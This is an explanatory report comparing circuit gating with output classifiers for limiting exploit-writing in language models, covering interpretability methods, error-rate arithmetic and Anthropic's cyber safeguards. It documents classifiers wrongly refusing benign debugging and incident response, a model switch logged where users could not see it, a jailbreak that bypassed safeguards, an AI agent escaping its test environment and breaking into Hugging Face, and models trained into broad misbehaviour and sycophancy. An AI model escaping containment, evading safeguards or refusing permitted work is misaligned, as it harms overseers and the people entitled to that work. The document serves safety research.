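# Gating Model Circuits to Limit Dangerous Capabilities, Compared with Output Filters

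## The proposal and the terms it needs

Circuit gating is a proposed way to limit dangerous uses of an AI language model. Developers now mostly do this by checking the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. With circuit gating, a developer would instead look for the parts of the model that carry out a dangerous task, then switch them off, weaken them, or call in a reviewer when they become active. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists two goals of the field that gating would combine: monitoring models for cognition related to dangerous behaviour, and modifying their internal mechanisms.

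### One request and three places to act

An exploit is a program or an input that lets an attacker use a software flaw, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. Criminals want exploits, but security engineers also write them to show that a bug is serious and to check that a patch closes it. Exploit writing is therefore a dual-use skill, meaning one that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The wording of a request such as "write a working exploit for this bug" may not show which purpose is behind it.

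A developer who wants to stop a criminal from getting an exploit from a model can filter the model's text. An output filter is a classifier that scans the model's answer and blocks content it flags as harmful. Developers usually pair it with a classifier that scans the request, and AI companies already use such pairs on cybersecurity traffic. Filtering doesn't change the model, so the model can still produce the exploit even if the filter keeps it from reaching the user.

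The developer can also act on the activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request. Software running alongside the model can read these numbers and change them before the computation continues. Activations exist only for that request, so a developer could change them for one user and not for another.

The remaining option is to act on the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns any input into activations. More training can teach the model to refuse. "Unlearning" methods edit the weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject, and some researchers train models from the start with a removable module for the dangerous capability. An ordinary weight edit affects every user of a deployment. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) object in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that a company therefore withholds from vetted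 defenders whatever it withholds from anonymous users.

A gate is any mechanism that switches off or weakens chosen components of a model, either always or only under some condition. It can act on the activations or the weights. To tell a gate from a filter, Vanagas and colleagues measure how far the model's accuracy on a subject falls towards chance, and how well a small classifier can still recover the right answers from the activations. If the model's accuracy collapses but the classifier still works, the intervention amounts to a filter, wherever in the model it sits. If the classifier's accuracy falls as well, the intervention has removed some of the knowledge.

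### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer $\ell$, for an input $x$, as

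$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\big)$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the starting list, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ contribute. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.)

$\text{Attn}_k$ comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a blend of their information, weighted by relevance, to the current token's stream. $\text{MLP}_k$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's stream at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden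 Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP then combines them into the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the extended text. Writing an exploit several hundred tokens long takes several hundred passes through the model.

This additive design makes gating conceivable. Since the stream is a sum, an engineer can remove one component's contribution and leave the rest running. The same design makes gating risky, because every later component works from the total and may depend on the missing part. There are many components to choose from. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 individual neurons, in each of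 five models with two to four billion parameters.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly does not work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

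Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as "unsafe code". They usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers $v$ as long as the activation. Multiplying the activation and $v$ entry by entry and summing the results gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. A direction represents some concepts well, but others seem to need curved or more complicated shapes.

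A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. For an activation $x$, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

The $v_i$ are the feature directions, the $f_i(x)$ measure how strongly each feature is active (most are zero), $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the SAE does not capture. Training rewards a small $\epsilon$ and penalises using many features at once. It does not specify which concepts to find, so people or other models have to label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

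A gate that acts only on labelled features leaves the leftover term $\epsilon$ unchanged, and that term is more than noise. When Marks and colleagues deleted it from the residual stream of two small models, they severely disrupted the models' performance.

### Circuits, and ways to test them

A circuit is a set of connected model components, such as attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features, that together produce a particular behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a simple one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from another prompt,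 the model answered Sacramento.

That is good evidence that the Texas step was real, but the map was incomplete. The model also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A circuit traced on one prompt explains only that prompt, so a developer who wants to gate a kind of task needs a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs across many examples of that task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives an example of such recurrence by comparing graphs for the same concept over 100 prompts. The outer parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but a core of features recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The core was most consistent for toxicity and sentiment and less consistent for reasoning, where the circuit was more spread out.

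Three tools do most of the work on circuits.

- Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value, to see what depends on it. The comparison has to be fair, because knocking out any large group of components does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore ablate a random group of the same size and make-up as well, and credit the circuit only with the extra damage.
- Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction to change behaviour: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common recipe for $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show the behaviour, do the same for prompts that do not, and take the difference.
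- A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. It changes nothing in the model. An accurate probe shows that some information is present in the activations, and Barez and colleagues warn that the model may never use that information.

The argument for gating depends on distinguishing directions, circuits and capabilities, which are easy to confuse. A direction is one pattern at one place in the model. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them, usually across several layers. A capability is something the model can do, and researchers measure it by success on a set of tasks. Changing a direction can change what a model does without removing a capability. For example, researchers have found directions that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but pushing the model towards refusal does not remove its ability to do what the user asked.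 A circuit also differs from a capability, because a model may have several circuits that reach the same result. In addition, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas writing an exploit takes a long series of such choices.

### Counting errors

To compare a gate with a filter, one has to count mistakes in the same way for both. Let $TP$ be the number of harmful requests that a safeguard catches and $FN$ the number it misses. Let $FP$ be the number of harmless requests it wrongly flags and $TN$ the number it rightly lets through. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches:

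$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, so a precision figure means very little without the mix of traffic behind it. For example, a filter might have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. If 10,000 of the requests were harmful, its precision would be about 91%.

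Most classifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting raises both recall and the false positive rate. Any safeguard can block little legitimate work if it misses enough attacks, so a fair comparison holds recall equal and measures how much legitimate work each safeguard blocks.

A gate may never flag anything, which makes its errors harder to count. One workable rule is to count a harmful request as caught if the model can no longer complete it, and a harmless request as a false positive if the model would have completed it without the gate but now fails. Users may not notice when an answer about their own code gets slightly worse, though they would notice a refusal.

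For this reason, internal interventions also need a measure of selectivity, which is how little the intervention changes apart from its target. Barez and colleagues propose a score for this, which they call "specificity". It divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A score near 1 means that the intervention changed little else among the behaviours tested. For exploit writing, the obvious controls are finding bugs, explaining them and writing patches, since defenders need these related skills.

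### The case for gating in five premises

Someone who argues that developers should gate exploit construction instead of filtering text is committed to all of the following.

1. The dangerous behaviour has a recurring internal signature. Something recognisable happens inside the model across different bugs, programming languages and phrasings of the request.
2. The components behind that signature are causally necessary. Without them the model fails at the task, so they are more than a by-product of the topic coming up.
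3. Permitted work does not need those components. A defender can still get a bug explained or a patch written.
4. Acting on the components stops the behaviour, even when someone tries to restore it.
5. At equal recall, this wrongly blocks less legitimate work than a filter does.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Li and Subramani show this for the first three on six ordinary tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. They built a circuit for every example of a task and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, this common set made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under one of their two methods. But for the logic puzzles, removing the common set did little more harm than removing a random one, so the recurring parts were barely necessary. Across the tasks, removing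 a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. A circuit can therefore recur and be necessary for a task without being specific to it.

The pattern reversed for single neurons. They hardly recurred across examples, with the common set covering a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit. But that set was necessary and fairly selective, since removing it hurt the task in question far more than it hurt the others.

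A gate can also pass every test in normal use and then fail under attack. Vanagas and colleagues cite repeated findings that unlearning suppresses knowledge that further training restores. A gate can fail even without an attacker, because networks sometimes have a second pathway that takes over when the main one is disabled, just as the model had a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas".

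The premise about filters is a comparison, so it can be false even if the proposal is right about the model's internals. For example, a gate that spoils 2% of legitimate requests is worse than a filter that blocks 1% of them at the same recall. The premise can also be true when the causal premises are false. A probe might detect a signal that plays no part in producing exploits and still sort requests better than a classifier that uses only the text. That would justify reading the model's activations but not switching off any part of the model.

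## How precise current output filters are

Gating a model's circuits is worthwhile only if it makes fewer mistakes than the filters AI companies already use. Most of the public evidence on those filters' error rates comes from Anthropic, which described its early classifiers in a research paper and has since published several accounts of the classifiers used with its Claude Fable models.

### How a text classifier learns and where it draws the line

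Many modern text classifiers are language models that developers have retrained to produce a score instead of a reply. The developers collect texts and label each one harmful ($y = 1$) or harmless ($y = 0$). The classifier gives each text a probability $p$ of being harmful, and training adjusts the classifier's weights to make this penalty as small as possible:

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

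A harmless text that scores 0.1 receives a penalty of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.9 receives about 2.3, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

The developer then picks the threshold, the score above which the system blocks a text. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless texts have overlapping scores, because an attacker and a defender may send nearly the same request. Raising the threshold therefore lets more harmful texts through, while lowering it blocks more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups of scores better.

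### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built two classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote both permitted and restricted requests and answers. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also added ordinary, harmless conversations to reduce false positives.

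One classifier reads the request, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as an estimate crosses the threshold. Users don't have to wait for a check of the full answer, but a long answer gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives. One limit used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The share of multi-turn conversations that the whole system flagged could exceed the share that the unguarded model refused by at most 0.5 percentage points. The researchers therefore more or less chose the false positive rate, and the quality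 of the classifiers determined the recall at that rate.

An earlier prototype prioritized recall. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total by the researchers' estimate. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

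The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained new classifiers to block information on chemical weapons. They tested these classifiers on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

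That is a small number of refusals, but it depends on what people are talking about. Most chat traffic has nothing to do with chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues note that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. It also depends on how much the rules cover. When the team applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. Cybersecurity is harder on both counts, because programmers use AI models heavily and much ordinary programming involves the same bugs, memory errors and network code that attackers care about.

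### The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It gave Mythos to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and made Fable public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests.

In a later post on these safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories.

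| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
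| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. It shares a row with exploit development because, according to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifiers are therefore designed to block authorised testers too. These testers can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for looser safeguards, though Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block some allowed work by approved users.

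A gate on exploit construction would also stop the same tester. Any advantage of gating must come from the bottom two rows, where a filter blocks someone who wants a bug found, explained or fixed and doesn't need an exploit.

Anthropic blocks many of these requests deliberately. It sets the classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this range of blocked but probably benign requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches more of the harmful requests near the boundary. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only low-risk material. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It made the same choice in biology.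 According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it expected many false positives at first and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

Fable 5 is a poor guide to the best that text filtering can do, because many of its wrong blocks come from a cautious threshold. A developer who set a gate just as cautiously would also lose legitimate work.

When Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that developers who connect to Fable through its programming interface get a refusal unless they switch on the same fallback. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the change of model in a separate log rather than in the answer, so even professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which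 model had done the work.

It is unclear whether the Fable classifiers read only text. Anthropic describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a harmful task or when the model produces a harmful output. That description fits both a text classifier and one that also reads the main model's activations. Anthropic had already developed probes, which read activations, for the successor to the 2025 system (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). If Fable's classifiers include probes, its false positives are evidence about internal signals as well as text, so Fable can't serve as a clean example of text-only filtering.

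### How often Fable 5 blocked harmless work

At launch, Anthropic reported that the fallback fired in under 5% of all sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't give a false positive rate. An outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests for cyberattack planning, exploit development or defence evasion, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. That is a good sign for recall, but attackers can also spread a task over many messages.

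A figure per session is also hard to compare with one per request. Suppose a coding session contains 50 requests and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in the session is then

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per request, about 39% of such sessions would have at least one false alarm. Real requests within a session resemble each other, so false alarms will cluster and affect fewer sessions than this, but long tasks are still more likely to trigger one than short tasks.

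Outside evaluators ran into the blocks at once, because they test models on hard technical questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their figures:

- Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, saw the fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. Its classifiers labelled science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched models partway through.
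- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI also published two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference comes from questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test.

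Nobody was planning an attack in these tests, so nearly all of the blocks hit harmless users. But the tests don't measure the false positive rate for ordinary use. Testers ask difficult science and security questions far more often than the public does, the science blocks are little evidence about the cyber classifiers, and a security test may well include exploit tasks that Anthropic means to block. The figures do show that the error rate rises quickly when legitimate traffic comes close to the forbidden subject, as security engineers' daily work does.

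Individual complaints in June were consistent with this. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris on a test in which researchers asked Fable 5 to review the security of open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and it refused. In an article mainly about biology, Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, admitted the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

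By July, programmers with no interest in security were complaining too. According to *False Positives*, a report from the German IT publisher it-daily, Fable switched to Opus when asked to scan source code for unused lines. People writing low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and the words "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" could each trigger a block. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that marks code where the compiler relaxes some of its checks, so a classifier that reacts to it is using a poor proxy for harm. Advocates of gating hope to avoid such errors, since a model tidying up Rust code presumably isn't computing the steps of an exploit.

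Anecdotes like these can't establish a rate, because people post about the requests that fail. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline some requests, so a user who sees a refusal may not know whether that training or a classifier caused it. A switch to Opus is better evidence that a classifier was responsible.

### The July classifier and a blocked investigation

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls on Fable and Mythos. When Anthropic checked the report, all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

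The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with an additional classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is recall on one technique, and Anthropic did not quantify the increase in false positives. The company accepted that increase to block something that much weaker models would also do.

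The most serious reported case came later in July, when an autonomous OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment during an internal test of cyber capabilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to reconstruct what the agent had done. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost like using one. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), recounts the episode and an argument by David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group.

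Anthropic classes incident response and the study of malware as benign, so by its own standard most of these refusals were probably mistakes. Bianco calls the effect a "safety penalty" and thinks it falls mainly on defenders. An attacker can choose a local model with looser restrictions, whereas a company's security team often depends on what its cloud provider allows. In this case OpenAI had also switched off its production classifiers for the test, so the filters hindered only the people investigating the break-in. Bianco advises security teams to start by measuring how often AI models refuse their legitimate requests, a figure missing from most of the public debate.

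### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic said this version lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. But because the model was also better at cyber tasks, the company chose a wider safety margin and expected to keep blocking some benign uses.

The largest reported improvement came in November with Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chat, coding and office tools. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all of the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic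 says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

The number of blocks doesn't show a filter's precision, because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Suppose Fable 5.1 made 1,000 cyber blocks and Fable 5.2 made 400 on the same traffic. If both caught the same harmful requests, the 600 blocks that Fable 5.2 no longer made were all false positives, and precision rose by a factor of 2.5. That could be a rise from 2% to 5% or from 40% to 100%. If Fable 5.2 missed some harmful requests that Fable 5.1 had caught, precision might have risen by less or fallen.

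If Anthropic's claim of equal robustness means equal recall, at least 60% of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks must have been unnecessary. Anthropic would then have removed a large part of the overblocking by improving a filter, without giving up any protection. Anyone who argues for gates based on the complaints from June has to account for this, because the filter that gates would replace has already changed.

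The comparison is uncertain for three reasons. The traffic may have changed between the two versions, especially since Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October and some security professionals may have moved to Mythos. "Robustness" may also mean resistance to known jailbreaks rather than the broader ability to catch harmful requests. Finally, the count depends on what Anthropic considers harmful. If the classifiers stop an authorised tester from writing an exploit, Anthropic can count that as a correct block even though the tester considers it a false positive.

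Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published comparable block counts for its cyber safeguards, so there is no public figure for the precision of any major company's cyber filter and no way to tell whether Anthropic's are typical.

### What rare attacks do to precision

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall. The filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. The number of wrong blocks depends on the false positive rate, which applies to the other 999,900 requests. At a rate of 1%, precision is

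$$\frac{95}{95 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{95}{10{,}094} \approx 0.9\%$$

The filter blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. Lower rates help a great deal:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The false positive rate in the 0.38% row is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for chemical weapons. Even at that rate, about 39 of every 40 blocks would be mistakes. The 100 harmful requests are an assumption; with 1,000, precision at a 1% false positive rate would be almost 9%. Better recall would help much less, since catching all 100 attacks at the 1% rate would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

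A filter with low precision can still let most harmless requests through, as in the 1% case, where 99 out of 100 pass. Users care mostly about the false positive rate, while reviewers of blocked requests care about precision, because it determines how many harmless cases they read for each real one. A company may reasonably accept 10,000 wrong blocks if a weaker model answers those requests and the 95 attacks would have done great damage. Refusing 10,000 requests from people who are responding to a break-in would be harder to justify.

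The same arithmetic applies to a gate. If a gate has 95% recall and half of its interventions must be correct, it can wrongly intervene on only 95 of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about one in 10,500.

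## Whether exploit construction has an identifiable circuit

A gate could reach error rates that low only if a model builds exploits with components that it hardly uses for debugging and patching. No published study appears to trace a circuit for exploit writing in any model. The closest work is on how models recognise flawed code and why they sometimes write it, and Anthropic has reported which features were active in one model while it planned an exploit.

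### The stages of building an exploit

Writing an exploit involves a series of different tasks, some of which look much like ordinary programming. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) split the work into 16 steps and tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then had up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. For the harder steps, a checking program ran the model's code on freshly randomised values, so a model couldn't pass just by claiming success.

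Lee and Brumley group the steps into five tiers, shown in the last five rows of this table. The top row adds the search for a flaw, which their models could skip because they had the patch. The middle column is a rough judgement of which harmless work needs the same skills. Each score is the number of flaws on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Stage | Harmless work with similar demands | Eight public models | Claude Mythos Preview |
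|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Code review | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reach the flawed code | Writing tests | 38 to 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | Reproducing a bug before fixing it | 5 to 27 | 37 |
| Gain limited control of memory | Little outside security research | 0 to 16 | 35 |
| Extend that control beyond the sandbox | Little outside security research | 0 to 2 | 21 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | Little outside security research | 0 | 18 |

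The sandbox is a walled-off region of memory meant to contain the damage from a flaw. Mythos Preview was a research model Anthropic had not released to the public. The scores date from May 2026, and newer models have come out since, but the pattern across the stages is still useful for deciding where to look for a circuit.

Finding, reaching and triggering a flaw are poor targets for a gate, because a developer has to trigger a bug to understand it and try to trigger it again after patching to check the fix. Anthropic says in its description of the benchmark that a program that triggers a bug shows that the bug is reachable, which is far from showing that an attacker could do harm with it.

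Gaining control of memory is a better candidate for having its own circuit motif, because it requires turning a malfunction into a reliable way to read or change memory, which few programmers outside security ever need to do. Scores also drop sharply at this stage. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws, gained limited control on 13 and got past the sandbox on 2.

Scores may drop in the later stages because those stages need more of the general reasoning that every hard programming task needs, so the drop doesn't show that separate machinery is involved. Mythos Preview may likewise have done well because it was the stronger model overall. Its 18 complete exploits covered several kinds of flaw, whereas the public models did much better on one kind than on others. Either a reusable exploit-building skill or better general reasoning would produce that pattern.

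Chaining the steps together looks like the least distinctive part of exploit construction. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview typically had limited control by turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200. During such a run, a model has to read source code, test ideas, interpret errors and keep track of a plan, as it would in any long software project. A gate that weakened those abilities would ruin the model for programmers.

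One motif also might not cover all exploits. Every flaw in ExploitBench was in a single program, and the harder stages all concern memory. Some exploits, such as those that misuse a badly configured service, never corrupt memory, and a gate trained on browser exploits might miss them.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher has a candidate circuit $S$ for exploit construction. The researcher has four things to show about it, which require different experiments.

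**Correlation** means that $S$ is more active when the model builds exploits than when it does comparable work. This is the easiest of the four to show because the researcher only has to record activations.

**Necessity** means that the model does worse without $S$. Barez and colleagues score it as the share of performance that disappears. If $M$ is the model's average score on exploit tasks, then

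$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

If a model solves 40 of 100 exploit tasks before the ablation and 10 after it, the necessity score is 0.75. That score is weak evidence of an exploit circuit if removing a random set of parts of the same size leaves the model solving only 12. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the same matched random comparison that Li and Subramani used.

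**Sufficiency** means that $S$ can do the job more or less alone. The researcher keeps $S$ running and replaces the activations of everything else with reference values, often taken from a run on a different prompt:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ intact})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

**Specificity** is how little removing $S$ affects other behaviours. It depends on which behaviours the researcher tests, so a circuit can look specific because nobody tested the other tasks it supports.

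A gate mostly needs its circuit to be necessary and specific. The circuit doesn't strictly have to be sufficient, because disabling one essential part can stop the whole process. But testing for sufficiency helps show how much of the mechanism hasn't been identified. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely all of small, necessary and sufficient, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. The parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or act as backups. Leaving them out is tolerable in a scientific explanation, but an attacker who can retry many times may need only one of those unusual cases.

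Swapping activations between two runs is a particularly useful test for dual-use skills. A researcher could give the model the same flaw twice, asking for a patch the first time and an exploit the second, and then copy the activations of $S$ from the exploit run into the patch run. Let $M$ now measure how strongly the model favours exploit code over a patch. The share of the difference that $S$ carries is

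$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{patch run with } S \text{ copied in}) - M(\text{patch run})}{M(\text{exploit run}) - M(\text{patch run})}$$

A value near 1 means that $S$ carries most of the difference between the two runs, and a value near 0 means that it carries very little. Both prompts concern the same vulnerable code, so a general "this is about security" signal should cancel out. The result would therefore be much more informative to a developer than finding a feature that activates whenever a user mentions exploits.

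### Why active features may not be causes

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tested how often the most conspicuous features matter. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. They picked the 100 SAE features whose activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one, and 100 by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a bad answer.

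Their SAE typically had about two million features, far too many to ablate one at a time. Attribution gets around this with calculus. For feature $i$ at token $t$, the estimate is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the model's activation and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely as the activation changes. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and its activity makes the bad answer more likely. The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the change in activation, so it can be badly wrong for large changes.

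Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered the model with each feature in turn. More of the features chosen by attribution could push it towards or away from misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. A developer who gates the features most active during exploit writing would therefore probably miss some that affect it more.

A feature can strongly affect a behaviour without being specific to it. The same feature ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature responded to heated political writing, and steering with it increased broad misbehaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. A feature for "aggressive technical action" might likewise contribute to both exploits and much legitimate work.

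### What attribution graphs can explain

An attribution graph extends this approach from single features to a circuit. Each node is a feature that was active on one prompt, and each arrow estimates how much one feature directly raised or lowered another's activation. Barez and colleagues describe how Circuit Tracer, a widely used tool, builds such a graph.

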